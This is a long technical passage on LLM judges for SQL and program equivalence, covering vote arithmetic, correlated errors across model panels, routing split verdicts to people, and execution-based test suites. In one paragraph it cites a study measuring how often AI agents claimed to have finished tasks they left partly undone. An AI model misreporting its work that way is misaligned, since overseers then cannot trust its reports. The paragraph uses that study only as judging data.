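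The rule is cheaper, though. If the judge answers "equivalent" with probability p on a pair and runs are independent, the first three disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). Each disagreement costs two more calls, so the expected number is

3 + 2 × 3p(1 − p) = 3 + 6p(1 − p)

A system could reduce the number of calls slightly further by stopping as soon as one verdict has three votes, which sometimes happens on the fourth call. This takes 3 + 3p(1 − p) + 6p²(1 − p)² calls on average and gives the same verdict as all five runs.

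| How often the judge gives its usual verdict | Always five | Three, then five | Stop at three matching votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

o4-mini's three verdicts disagreed on 18% of program pairs, so the Microsoft rule would need about 3.4 calls per pair with that model. Its main disadvantage compared with always making five calls is delay, because the five calls can run at once, while the rule has to wait for the first three verdicts before deciding whether to make the other two.

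Microsoft's pseudocode can also return "unstable" as its final answer after five runs. Five yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, but there may be none if a reply contains no verdict or if the judge uses the team's longer scale. For example, two runs might return "equivalent", one "minor difference" and two "not equivalent". If a minor difference counts as equivalent, converting the labels to yes or no before voting prevents this split. It also avoids paying for extra runs when the first three verdicts are "equivalent", "minor difference" and "equivalent", which all count as the same answer.

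### The arithmetic of voting

From here on, let p be the chance that a single run is right about a particular pair. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the judge is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. For five runs, the corresponding formula is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

which gives 0.942. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the same formulas give 0.352 and 0.317.

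| One run right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

Voting over several runs makes the judge more likely to return the verdict it already gives most often for a pair, whether or not that verdict is right. This corrects occasional errors but makes persistent ones more consistent. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general case. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches that answer's probability, so if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that voting picks the right one falls to zero.

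Extra runs improve accuracy slowly when p is near one half. The invented judge that got the COUNT bug right on 60% of sampled runs would reach 68% with five runs and would need about 65 to reach 95%. Running the two queries on a few small databases would take less computation than 65 runs of the judge.

Voting can also make a judge's bias worse, because it is applied to each pair separately. In Singh and Bedathur's test, GPT-4 accepted 71% of the equivalent student queries and rejected 46% of the non-equivalent ones. If those rates had applied equally to every pair of each kind, a majority vote over three runs would have raised acceptance of equivalent queries to about 80% but lowered rejection of non-equivalent ones to 44%.

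### Independence and the average

The table assumes that runs on the same pair are independent and equally likely to be right. Independence seems roughly true for text-to-SQL, where Anavi and colleagues found almost no correlation between successive runs. The runs are not independent if the provider caches replies, because each later run then returns the first reply again and adds no information.

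*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of problem-solvers, gives a formula for the cases in between. If the correlation between voters is γ, the votes of n voters are about as informative as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, five runs count as 3.6, and a thousand runs count as about ten.

The paper also proves that a group of any size gets a case wrong if a shared circumstance makes every voter more likely to be wrong than right. When one judge votes repeatedly, the main shared circumstance is the pair being judged. All five runs use the same two queries and the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so if the model treats `COUNT(*)` as skipping NULLs in one run, it will probably do so in every run. After a great many votes, the error rate is therefore roughly the share of pairs that the judge is more likely to get wrong than right.

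So putting a judge's average accuracy into the formulas is a mistake. A judge with 80% accuracy might be right 80% of the time on every pair, in which case five votes would raise its accuracy to 94.2%. Or it might always be right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would not change its accuracy.

More votes can even lower the average. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half:

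| Runs | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 61.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

In this invented case, overall accuracy rises at first with more runs because the easier pairs improve quickly, then falls below that of a single run as the harder pairs slowly get worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in real models, with majority voting making small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems tested.

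### Persistent errors on PolyHuman

The most direct evidence about voting on equivalence comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 program pairs. A majority vote would have contradicted the label on 35 of the 360 pairs labelled equivalent and 46 of the 540 labelled non-equivalent, or 81 pairs (9%) in total.

The paper describes these 81 pairs in two ways. In the main text, they are all the pairs among the 900 on which at least two runs were wrong. But the summary of the filtering narrows the 900 pairs to the 162 unstable ones and then to the 81, which suggests that the researchers looked for errors only among the unstable pairs. If so, the 81 would exclude every pair that o4-mini got wrong all three times, and those are the clearest persistent errors.

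Whether voting helped depends on which description is right. If all 81 come from the 162 unstable pairs, the model was mostly wrong on those 81 and mostly right on the other 81. A single run would be right on a third of the first group and two-thirds of the second, or 81 pairs in total. The majority vote is also right on 81, so the extra calls did not improve accuracy.

If the 81 come from all 900 pairs, all three runs may have been wrong on some of them. In that case, more of the split votes had a correct majority, and the gain from voting could be anything from zero to 6 percentage points. It would be 6 points if the model got all 81 wrong in every run, because each of the 162 unstable pairs would then have had exactly one wrong verdict, which the vote would correct.

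The main text is probably right, since it states the criterion explicitly and calculates error rates out of all 360 equivalent and 540 non-equivalent pairs. The size of the gain is still a guess. On the 7,500 pairs in the main PolyHuman test, o4-mini's single verdicts were right about 87% of the time. If the 900 pairs were about as hard, voting raised accuracy from 87% to 91%, and o4-mini was wrong on all three runs for about 56 of the 81 pairs.

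Three runs can't show for certain that an error is persistent. A judge that is right 60% of the time on a pair still has a 35% chance of being wrong on at least two of three runs, so some of the 81 may be due to chance.

The same doubt applies to the attempt to correct the verdicts on these pairs. Sun and colleagues ran the 81 pairs again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and counted a pair as corrected if all three new verdicts matched the label. Nine pairs (11%) passed this test. But a judge that is right half the time on a pair would pass 12.5% of the time even with the original prompt. Rerunning the original prompt on the same pairs would have shown how many of the nine corrections were due to the new prompt.

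The 72 remaining pairs include the 17 whose labels turned out to be wrong. Correcting those labels changes which kind of error looks more common. Against the original labels, the majority vote falsely rejected 9.7% of equivalent pairs and falsely accepted 8.5% of non-equivalent ones. After moving the 17 pairs to the non-equivalent class, the rates are about 5% and 8%. Voting could not have revealed the bad labels, and a better judge would still have been marked wrong on those pairs.

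### How much other judges gain

A team doesn't need labels to work out the most that voting could improve accuracy. Voting changes only the verdicts that differ from the majority, so it can't raise accuracy by more than their share of all single verdicts. That share was 6% for o4-mini with three runs.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge eight times on each of 774 records of tasks that an AI agent had left partly undone. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed to have finished. The eight verdicts were unanimous on 91.1% of records, and a single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. Voting could therefore have improved accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, and it would have required eight runs per record instead of one. When the researchers redrew the verdicts at random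 from the eight, the study's main rates all changed by less than one percentage point.

The best measurement of how much voting improves accuracy against human labels comes from another yes-or-no task. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked judges whether a long piece of AI output met one stated requirement, such as citing sources in a given format. They tested voting with six models on a fifth of their 2,458 items. Voting improved accuracy, but three to five votes gave most of the gain and further votes added very little. Peng and colleagues attribute this plateau to consistent errors, which extra votes can't correct.

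The gains were larger for records of coding work, which averaged 49,000 tokens, than for research reports, which averaged 7,000. A judge reading a long record may find the crucial line on one run and miss it on the next, and voting can correct such misses. Voting may also help when a judge compares two long programs, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recommends running the judge 11 times. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 about 86% of the time, and it took 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. These percentages measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that always chose the worse answer would match its own majority verdict every time.

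Most of the instability came from a few questions. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of runs differed from the majority verdict, while for about eight of the 29 questions, more than 20% did. Running the judge a fixed 11 times would therefore be wasteful for most of the questions. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the changes in verdict come from the order rather than from random sampling.

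Shuffling the order is a good idea in itself. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose between two answers, repeating each prompt and also varying the wording and the order. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to under 1%, but the paper's measure of how much the verdict depends on the wording rose almost fivefold. Randomness at temperature 1 had partly hidden the differences between wordings, which became clearer at temperature 0 because each wording then tended to produce a fixed verdict.

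Five identical calls to such a judge at temperature zero mostly return the same answer. Varying the wording and the order of the two queries across calls produces some disagreement among the votes. However, an equal number of calls in each order can produce a tie. Feng and colleagues found that the estimated effect of lowering Qwen's temperature on accuracy changed by almost 10 points depending on whether they treated a two-two tie as no answer or broke it with a coin flip.

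They also used a separate batch of calls to predict, for each of five setups, whether one call or a vote would work better. On 120 new items, the predicted option beat the other by 5.9 points on average. A team with even a small labelled set could make the same comparison before paying for three or five times as many calls.

Giving some votes more weight than others seems to achieve little. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) weighted eight answers by various signals of how reliable each was, across eight models and five datasets. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases. The paper also found that when models reasoned before answering, the set of problems that voting could decide shrank by a factor of 2.7, mainly because the models were wrong less often.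 If that applies to judges too, voting will matter less as models improve.

### Knowing when to stop

A system can decide after each run whether to continue, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. The usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes is a Beta-Bernoulli rule. It starts by treating every value of p, the probability of a given answer, as equally likely and updates after each run. If nine of ten runs give that answer, p lies between about 59% and 98% with 95% probability. The system stops when this range is narrow enough.

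Anavi and colleagues trained a small model to make the decision instead, using their 100 runs on each of 127 text-to-SQL questions. In each run, the generated query either returned the expected table or did not, and they define consistency as the share of runs with the more common outcome. Consistency has converged if it stays within five percentage points of its current value for the next 30 runs. At each step, the model uses the number of runs so far, the current consistency and how much it has recently varied to predict whether it has converged.

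Their best version typically missed the true point of convergence by about 8 runs, compared with 13 for the Beta-Bernoulli rule, and used 35% fewer calls in total. It used 42% fewer calls on the questions that converged within ten runs, which made up a fifth of the total. On questions that converged late, it sometimes used more calls than the Beta-Bernoulli rule but gave a better estimate.

In this study, Anavi and colleagues simulated an imperfect judge, rather than using a language model, by flipping 5% or 15% of the outcomes at random. Their method got only slightly worse. Repetition averages out random errors, but a real judge's errors need not be random, as the researchers acknowledge. A real judge may make the same mistake about a query every time, which would make its consistency look high and cause the method to stop early with the wrong outcome.

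Their method is also more precise than most users of an equivalence judge need. Estimating consistency to within five points takes dozens of runs, but a majority vote only requires knowing which verdict is more common. If every value of p was equally likely at the start, the chance that the judge usually gives the opposite verdict is 1 in 16 after three matching verdicts and 1 in 64 after five. So a rule as simple as Microsoft's can be good enough for voting, even though three runs give very little evidence about whether p is 75% or 95%.

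### Split verdicts as a warning

When the runs disagree, a system can decline to answer or pass the pair to a better check or a person, instead of taking the majority answer. Liu and colleagues classify this as selective prediction, in which a system answers only some cases to be more accurate on those.

Having people check only the pairs on which the judge's verdicts split can save a lot of time. At ten minutes per pair, the time Zhao and colleagues report for SQL experts, a person would need 150 hours to check all 900 PolyHuman pairs, but 27 hours to check the 162 on which o4-mini's verdicts split. In a small pilot test, Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 pairs of chatbot answers, and all the disagreement came from ten of the pairs.

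But three runs would have missed about half of those ten. Two runs disagreed 6.4% of the time in the pilot, so three runs would have disagreed on about 9.6% of the 50 comparisons, or roughly five. A team that wants to catch most of the close calls has to run the judge more times on every pair, including the easy ones.

A split can also result from a gap in the prompt, such as a missing rule about NULLs. A majority vote then follows the assumption that most runs made, which may be wrong for the database. Someone who reads the replies on a split pair can spot the gap and add the missing rule, which may also correct many other verdicts.

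The dissenting run may also be the one that is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 answers to each of 150 open questions from three models, and when the majority was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time. An equivalence judge has only two possible verdicts, so any split includes the correct one, and the minority may be able to prove its verdict with a counterexample. If two runs call the COUNT bug pair equivalent and the third describes a database with one zero-stock part and no shipments, running both queries on that data in a real database will show within seconds that the third is right.

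A simpler option for users who mainly fear false acceptance is to accept a pair only if every run returns "equivalent". The table compares this rule with a majority vote for some invented pairs, using three independent runs.

| Pair | One run says "equivalent" | Majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| Not equivalent | 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| Not equivalent | 95% | 99.3% | 85.7% |

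For a query optimizer, the unanimous rule is clearly better than the majority rule. It rejects more than a quarter of the good rewrites in the first row, which loses some speed, but it stops most of the bad ones in the second. It helps little in the third row, where the judge is almost always wrong.

Unanimity is therefore weak evidence on the pairs where a mistake is hardest to notice. If the estimate from PolyHuman is right, sending o4-mini's 162 split pairs to a person would still have left about 56 of its 738 unanimous verdicts, or nearly 8%, in conflict with their labels. Some of those labels were faulty, but most of the other conflicts would be mistakes by the judge.

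## Is a panel of different models better than one model repeated?

Running one judge many times can't correct an error that it makes on most runs, but another model might not make that error. If one judge treats `COUNT(*)` as skipping NULLs, a model from another company may correctly treat it as counting every row. A panel combines several models' verdicts on the same pair, so it can correct persistent errors as long as most of its members don't share them.

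Sun and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash the 81 PolyHuman pairs that o4-mini had misjudged in at least two of three runs. A step-by-step prompt had corrected o4-mini on nine of them. The other 72 divide as follows:

| Models that agreed with the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both Opus and Gemini | 19 |
| Only Opus | 17 |
| Only Gemini | 12 |
| Neither | 24 |

If o4-mini kept its usual verdict on these pairs, a panel of all three models would agree with the label on 19 of them. The number of wrong verdicts the panel would actually correct is less certain, because 17 of the 72 labels were faulty.

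The panel could also introduce errors. Sun and colleagues ran the other two models only on pairs that o4-mini had failed, so nobody knows how often Opus and Gemini would outvote a correct o4-mini. If they did so on 19 of the remaining 819 pairs, or 2.3%, the panel would gain nothing.

Opus and Gemini had somewhat different strengths. In 14 of the 17 pairs that only Opus got right, o4-mini had made a mistake in tracing what the code does. Six of the 12 pairs that only Gemini got right involved a gap in o4-mini's knowledge, such as how a library function behaves. Sun and colleagues suggest giving each model the work it does best, but these counts are small.

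### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three judges each misjudge 25 of 125 pairs, so each has an accuracy of 80%. The result of a majority vote depends on how their errors overlap:

| Overlap of errors | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 125 (100%) |
| As much as chance predicts (independent errors) | 64 | 48 | 12 | 1 | 112 (89.6%) |
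| Complete (fully shared errors) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 (80%) |

The panel corrects more than half of each judge's mistakes when errors are independent, but when errors are fully shared it returns the same verdicts as any one member at three times the cost. A unanimous verdict is also less reliable when errors are shared. It is right 98.5% of the time (64 of 65) with independent errors (second row) and only 80% of the time with fully shared errors (third row).

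The usual argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. If voters are right more often than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. The theorem also assumes that voters are equally competent and independent of one another (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026).

A panel can be less accurate than its best member when some judges are weaker than others, even if their errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, so a team that knows which judge is best would do better to use it alone.

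### How much models' errors overlap

The best measurements of how much judges' errors overlap come from tasks other than equivalence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula given earlier for correlated votes, the nine judges are equal to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

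| Dataset | Nine judges, majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli notes that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best judge. But the best judge is easy to identify only after someone has labelled the test items. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a team that picked its judge on one dataset might have picked the wrong one for the other, a risk that a panel partly reduces.

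All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of those, they disagreed about which wrong label to give, which would have warned a user. An equivalence question has only one wrong answer, so a panel that is entirely wrong is always unanimous and gives no such warning.

Kohli's figures may overstate how much the models' errors would overlap on SQL. A third of the items were those people disagreed on most, and if the models shared a reasonable reading that narrowly lost the human vote, the study counted it as a shared error. Semantic equivalence has a correct answer, though faulty labels can still make shared correct answers look like shared errors.

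Other studies also find that judges' errors overlap substantially. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training seed still shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives several reasons to expect such errors, including training on the same text, similar architectures and reused prompts.

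Choosing models from different developers should still help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or a base architecture. In one extreme case, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. When two accurate models were both wrong, they were also more likely to choose the same answer than two weak models were, so panels may become less useful as models improve.

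In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a better way of combining the answers might score much higher. For equivalence, a high figure of this kind would be very weak evidence of that, because there are only two possible verdicts. Whenever two judges disagree, one of them is right, even if one always says "equivalent" and the other always says "not equivalent".

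This also limits the benefit of combining judges with opposite biases, as Sun and colleagues propose doing. Mistral 7B accepted almost every PolyHuman pair. If it joined two other judges, the majority would almost always accept a pair that either of the others accepted. The panel would become more lenient while gaining little information about the code.

### Adding a weak judge to a stronger one

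The production audit by Liu and colleagues also tested panels, though again for faithfulness to a question, not equivalence. The researchers combined GPT-4o mini, the judge that had flagged most of the good queries, with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini. The counts below follow from the published rates for the 234 labelled queries:

| Rule | Bad queries caught (of 42) | Good queries flagged (of 192) | Kappa |
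|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini alone | 27 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Flag only if both judges flag | 24 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Flag if either judge flags | 39 | 148 | 0.07 |

Requiring both judges to flag a query removed three correct flags and no false ones. The drop in kappa from 0.63 to 0.57 therefore comes from three queries, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The disagreements are stronger evidence against the pairing. The two judges gave different verdicts on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of them. GPT-4o mini was right on the other 12, all bad queries that GPT-5.4 mini had missed. But GPT-4o mini also flagged 139 good queries that GPT-5.4 mini had passed, and the verdicts alone don't show which of these 151 flags were correct.

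The disagreements would probably have been less one-sided on the 200 random queries, where the two judges' kappas were closer (0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 0.67 for GPT-5.4 mini).

### Three strong judges and the effect of abstaining

Liu and colleagues then combined GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 into a panel. They tried a majority vote and unanimity routing, in which the panel decides a query only if all its members agree and sends the rest to people.

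| Judge or rule | Kappa on the queries decided | Share decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 100% |
| Majority of the three | 0.73 | 100% |
| All three agree | 0.79 | 89.7% |
| All three and GPT-4o mini agree | 0.83 | 29.0% |

The majority vote barely improved on Qwen alone, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

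The panel's kappa of 0.79 leaves out the 24 queries (10.3%) on which the three models disagreed, which were harder than average. As Liu and colleagues point out, the rise from 0.73 doesn't mean that the panel became a better judge. On the other 210 queries, each model's verdicts are identical to the panel's, so Qwen alone would also score 0.79 on them. In the last row of the table, adding the weak judge raised kappa to 0.83 but left 71% of the queries for people to decide.

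Routing split queries to a person is still useful, because the person can correct the majority vote's errors on them. The published figures imply that the majority vote was wrong on about 17 of the 234 queries, including about seven of the 24 split ones. A random selection of 24 queries would have included only about two of the errors. But about ten errors were in unanimous verdicts, which nobody would have reviewed.

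Those remaining errors suggest that the judges tend to be wrong on the same queries. Liu and colleagues describe their strong judges as decorrelated, but their figures imply that GPT-5.4 mini was wrong on 24 queries, Qwen on 19, and both on 12. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about two.

Running all three judges costs about $31 per 1,000 queries, nearly all of it for Opus, plus $15 to $30 for people to check the split cases. Qwen alone costs about $0.10 on a team's own hardware, and it was right on 98% of the 200 random queries. The company now uses Qwen for routine work and the panel for high-stakes runs.

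A panel can also reject a query if any member rejects it, instead of sending disagreements to people. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule with every combination of six open models. The models judged whether each of 492 machine-written queries matched a request in English, and the researchers determined which queries were correct by running them on ten databases.

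Adding a member to such a committee can't increase the number of queries it accepts, good or bad. Ullah and Serwadda therefore scored each committee by the share of good queries it accepted minus the share of bad queries it accepted. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer bad queries and still accepted many good ones, but the results depended significantly on which models were combined.

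### A third judge for disagreements

Panels can save money by calling the last judge only when the others disagree. *FlinkEval* (Gliozzo, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade SQL for streaming data, which arrives continuously. Two models compared each machine-written query and its output with a reference query and its output, then answered "pass", "maybe" or "fail". If they disagreed, a third decided. The three were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

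The panel needed the third judge for 483 of 3,330 queries (14.5%), so it made about 2.15 calls per query instead of three. With yes-or-no verdicts, this method always gives the same answer as a majority vote of all three judges.

The rate varied from 12.0% for queries written by GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the five models tested, to 17.9% for those written by GPT-6-Astra. Judges may find it easier to agree on bad queries. GPT-6-Astra may also have favoured its own queries when judging, which would have made it disagree more often with the other judges. Gliozzo and colleagues acknowledge that using models as both query writers and judges could introduce bias.

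If the first two judges make the same mistake, the third never sees the query.

The members of a panel usually also share a prompt and its definition of a correct answer, and adding more judges can't settle whether that definition is right. In a second experiment, the *FlinkEval* panel graded the same 600 queries, written for deliberately vague requests, under two sets of instructions. 27.0% of the queries passed when the judges had to interpret each request in light of the reference query, and 74.8% passed when the reference was treated as only one acceptable answer.

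### Swapping the judge

Replacing a judge and repeating the analysis shows how much a result depends on that judge. *Functional Entropy* predicts that a model's first answer to a task is correct if most of the model's answers to that task are equivalent. The paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge equivalence, then replaced it and repeated the analysis.

The researchers evaluated these predictions using AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows two ways of scoring SQL written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

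| Equivalence judge | Sorting all the answers into groups | Comparing each answer with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.745 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.752 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.711 | 0.637 |

Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same developer, made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini lowered the second score by 0.065, the largest drop in the experiment. The researchers think grouping is harmed less because it depends on the overall pattern of verdicts, while the other method relies on each comparison separately.

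These scores don't measure how often the judges agreed on individual pairs. Even with the original judge, up to 45% of the correct SQL answers ended up outside the largest group of correct ones, but the predictions were still useful. Two judges could therefore give quite different verdicts and produce similar scores. Flash and Flash-Lite may also share many errors, which swapping one for the other wouldn't reveal.

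### Deciding which judges to admit

Liu and colleagues recommend two checks before adding a judge to a panel, using human-labelled queries from the team's own domain:

- The confidence interval for the judge's kappa should be clearly above zero.
- When the judge disagrees with another member, each should be right a fair share of the time.

GPT-4o mini failed both checks on the 234 queries, with a kappa interval of −0.02 to 0.09 and the 142–12 split. On the random queries, its interval was 0.24 to 0.58, so it would have passed the first check. A team should therefore run the checks on a sample that resembles the queries the panel will judge.

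GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen passed the second check, with their 19 disagreements split 12–7. But that check leaves out the queries on which two judges agree, so a pair can pass it even if both judges get many of the same queries wrong. These shared errors can be counted from the same labels, and GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen had 12.

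## When is running the code a better check than asking a model?

Every model in a panel can overlook the same missing filter. Running both queries on a database exposes the omission if the data include a row that the filter should remove. If the results differ on any database that obeys the schema, the queries are not semantically equivalent, but queries whose results match on one database may still differ on another.

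Likewise, a single input that gives different outputs proves that two programs are not equivalent. Even a thousand matching outputs don't prove equivalence, because the programs could still differ on an untested input. A few PolyHuman pairs got the wrong label for this reason.

### A missing filter

Suppose a manager asks for the salespeople who earn more than 50,000. The reference query has two conditions, and the machine-written one has only the first:

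```sql
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND salary > 50000;

SELECT name FROM staff WHERE dept = 'Sales';
```

The test database has four people:

| Name | Department | Salary | Reference query | Machine-written query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | 61,000 | returns her | returns her |
| Ben | Sales | 58,000 | returns him | returns him |
| Chloe | Sales | 72,000 | returns her | returns her |
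| Dev | Support | 44,000 | omits him | omits him |

The results match, so an execution check accepts the wrong query. Dev earns less than 50,000, but his row doesn't help because both queries leave out the support staff. To expose the error, the database needs someone who works in sales and earns too little:

| Name | Department | Salary | Reference query | Machine-written query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
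| Eve | Sales | 42,000 | omits her | returns her |

Adding rows at random is a slow way to get such a case. If 5% of salespeople earn 50,000 or less, a database with ten randomly chosen salespeople has a 60% chance of including none of them, and one with 60 still has a 5% chance. Random rows are even less likely to expose some other errors. If the machine-written query had used `>=` instead of `>`, only a salary of exactly 50,000 would reveal the mistake, though a person writing tests by hand would probably think to include that row.

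The new row must also satisfy the schema's constraints. If the schema required every salesperson to earn more than 50,000, Eve's row would violate that constraint and the two queries would be equivalent.

Empty results are especially weak evidence of equivalence. Zhao and colleagues point out that two very different queries can return the same result just because no row in the database satisfies either one.

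### Execution accuracy

Text-to-SQL benchmarks turn execution checks into a score called execution accuracy. This is the share of questions for which the machine-written query returns the same result as the reference on the benchmark's database. Graders differ on what counts as the same result. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, describe IBM's open-source grading software, which offers four versions:

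| Version | When it accepts a query |
|---|---|
| Exact | The results match, including row order if the query specifies one |
| Non-empty | The results match and are not empty |
| Subset | The results are not empty and match apart from missing or extra columns |
| BIRD | The results contain the same rows, ignoring duplicates and order |

The last version follows the rules of BIRD, a benchmark with large, realistic databases. Those rules ignore duplicate rows, which makes some errors impossible to detect. For example, one of the two earlier VIP queries lists each name once, and the other lists a name once per customer. Both return the same set of names on every database, so no test data could distinguish them under BIRD's rules.

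Rejecting a query because it returns an extra column is right under the semantic standard but may be a mistake under the practical one. Zhao and colleagues mention a text-to-SQL system whose prompt included an instruction not to select extra columns, which was meant to raise the system's execution accuracy.

IBM's software also allows several reference queries per question, scores the machine-written query against each and keeps the highest score. For example, "List the customers" could reasonably mean listing their names, their ID numbers or both.

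### How many wrong queries pass

In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) measured how often execution accuracy misjudged queries that text-to-SQL systems wrote for Spider and BIRD. They compared it with exact set matching, an older method that compares the clauses of the two queries without running them, and with their own method, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM). The table gives the range of error rates across systems and benchmarks, as shares of all queries.

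| Method | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 10.0% to 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Exact set matching | 1.1% to 6.1% | 3.2% to 28.9% |
| ETM | 0.0% to 0.3% | 0.0% to 2.7% |

Execution accuracy made no false rejections, which is what the semantic standard predicts, since a different result on a valid database is a counterexample.

The false acceptance rate is higher when measured over only the non-equivalent queries. The 23.0% figure is for C3, a system that prompts ChatGPT without solved examples. About 42% of C3's Spider queries were not equivalent to the reference, so execution accepted more than half of those. That is about as bad as GPT-4's 54% on the student queries. On BIRD, execution accepted 15% to 27% of the non-equivalent queries, depending on the system.

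These false acceptances were harmless on the benchmark's own data, because each query returned the same result as the reference. Many of the queries relied on something that was true of the data but that the schema didn't guarantee. For example, counting the values in a column gives the same number as counting rows only if the column has no blanks. A developer who plans to reuse the query should care about this, though someone who only wants today's answer may not.

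ETM compares queries without running them. It parses each one into a tree, applies 26 rules that preserve the query's meaning, and checks whether the trees match. Some rules apply only if the schema forbids NULLs or duplicates in a column. Ascoli and colleagues wrote the rules after studying false rejections on the same two benchmarks, so ETM may reject more equivalent queries elsewhere.

Their paper also shows how easily experts can mislabel a pair. It gives a pair like this one, with other table and column names, as an example of semantic equivalence:

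```sql
SELECT MAX(price) FROM products;

SELECT price FROM products ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1;
```

On an empty table, the first query returns one row containing NULL and the second returns no rows, so they are not equivalent. Running them would reveal this in seconds. Some of the labels used to calculate the published error rates may contain similar mistakes.

### Many databases instead of one

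A test suite runs both queries on several databases and accepts them as equivalent only if their results match on every one. Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed this for text-to-SQL in 2020, using a small set of slightly altered databases for each benchmark database.

The choice of test databases matters more than their number. One method is to make small changes to the reference query, such as dropping a condition or replacing `>` with `>=`, and keep a database only if at least one changed version returns a different result from the original on it. For the salary query, seven rows would catch most simple mistakes: three salespeople earning 49,999, 50,000 and 50,001, three support workers earning the same amounts, and a fourth salesperson with no recorded salary.

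Zhao and colleagues report that checking 1,000 pairs this way takes about 3 GB of storage and at least 75 minutes, or 4.5 seconds per pair. That is fine for grading a benchmark overnight. Ascoli and colleagues object that the method doesn't scale, because some queries run slowly on large databases.

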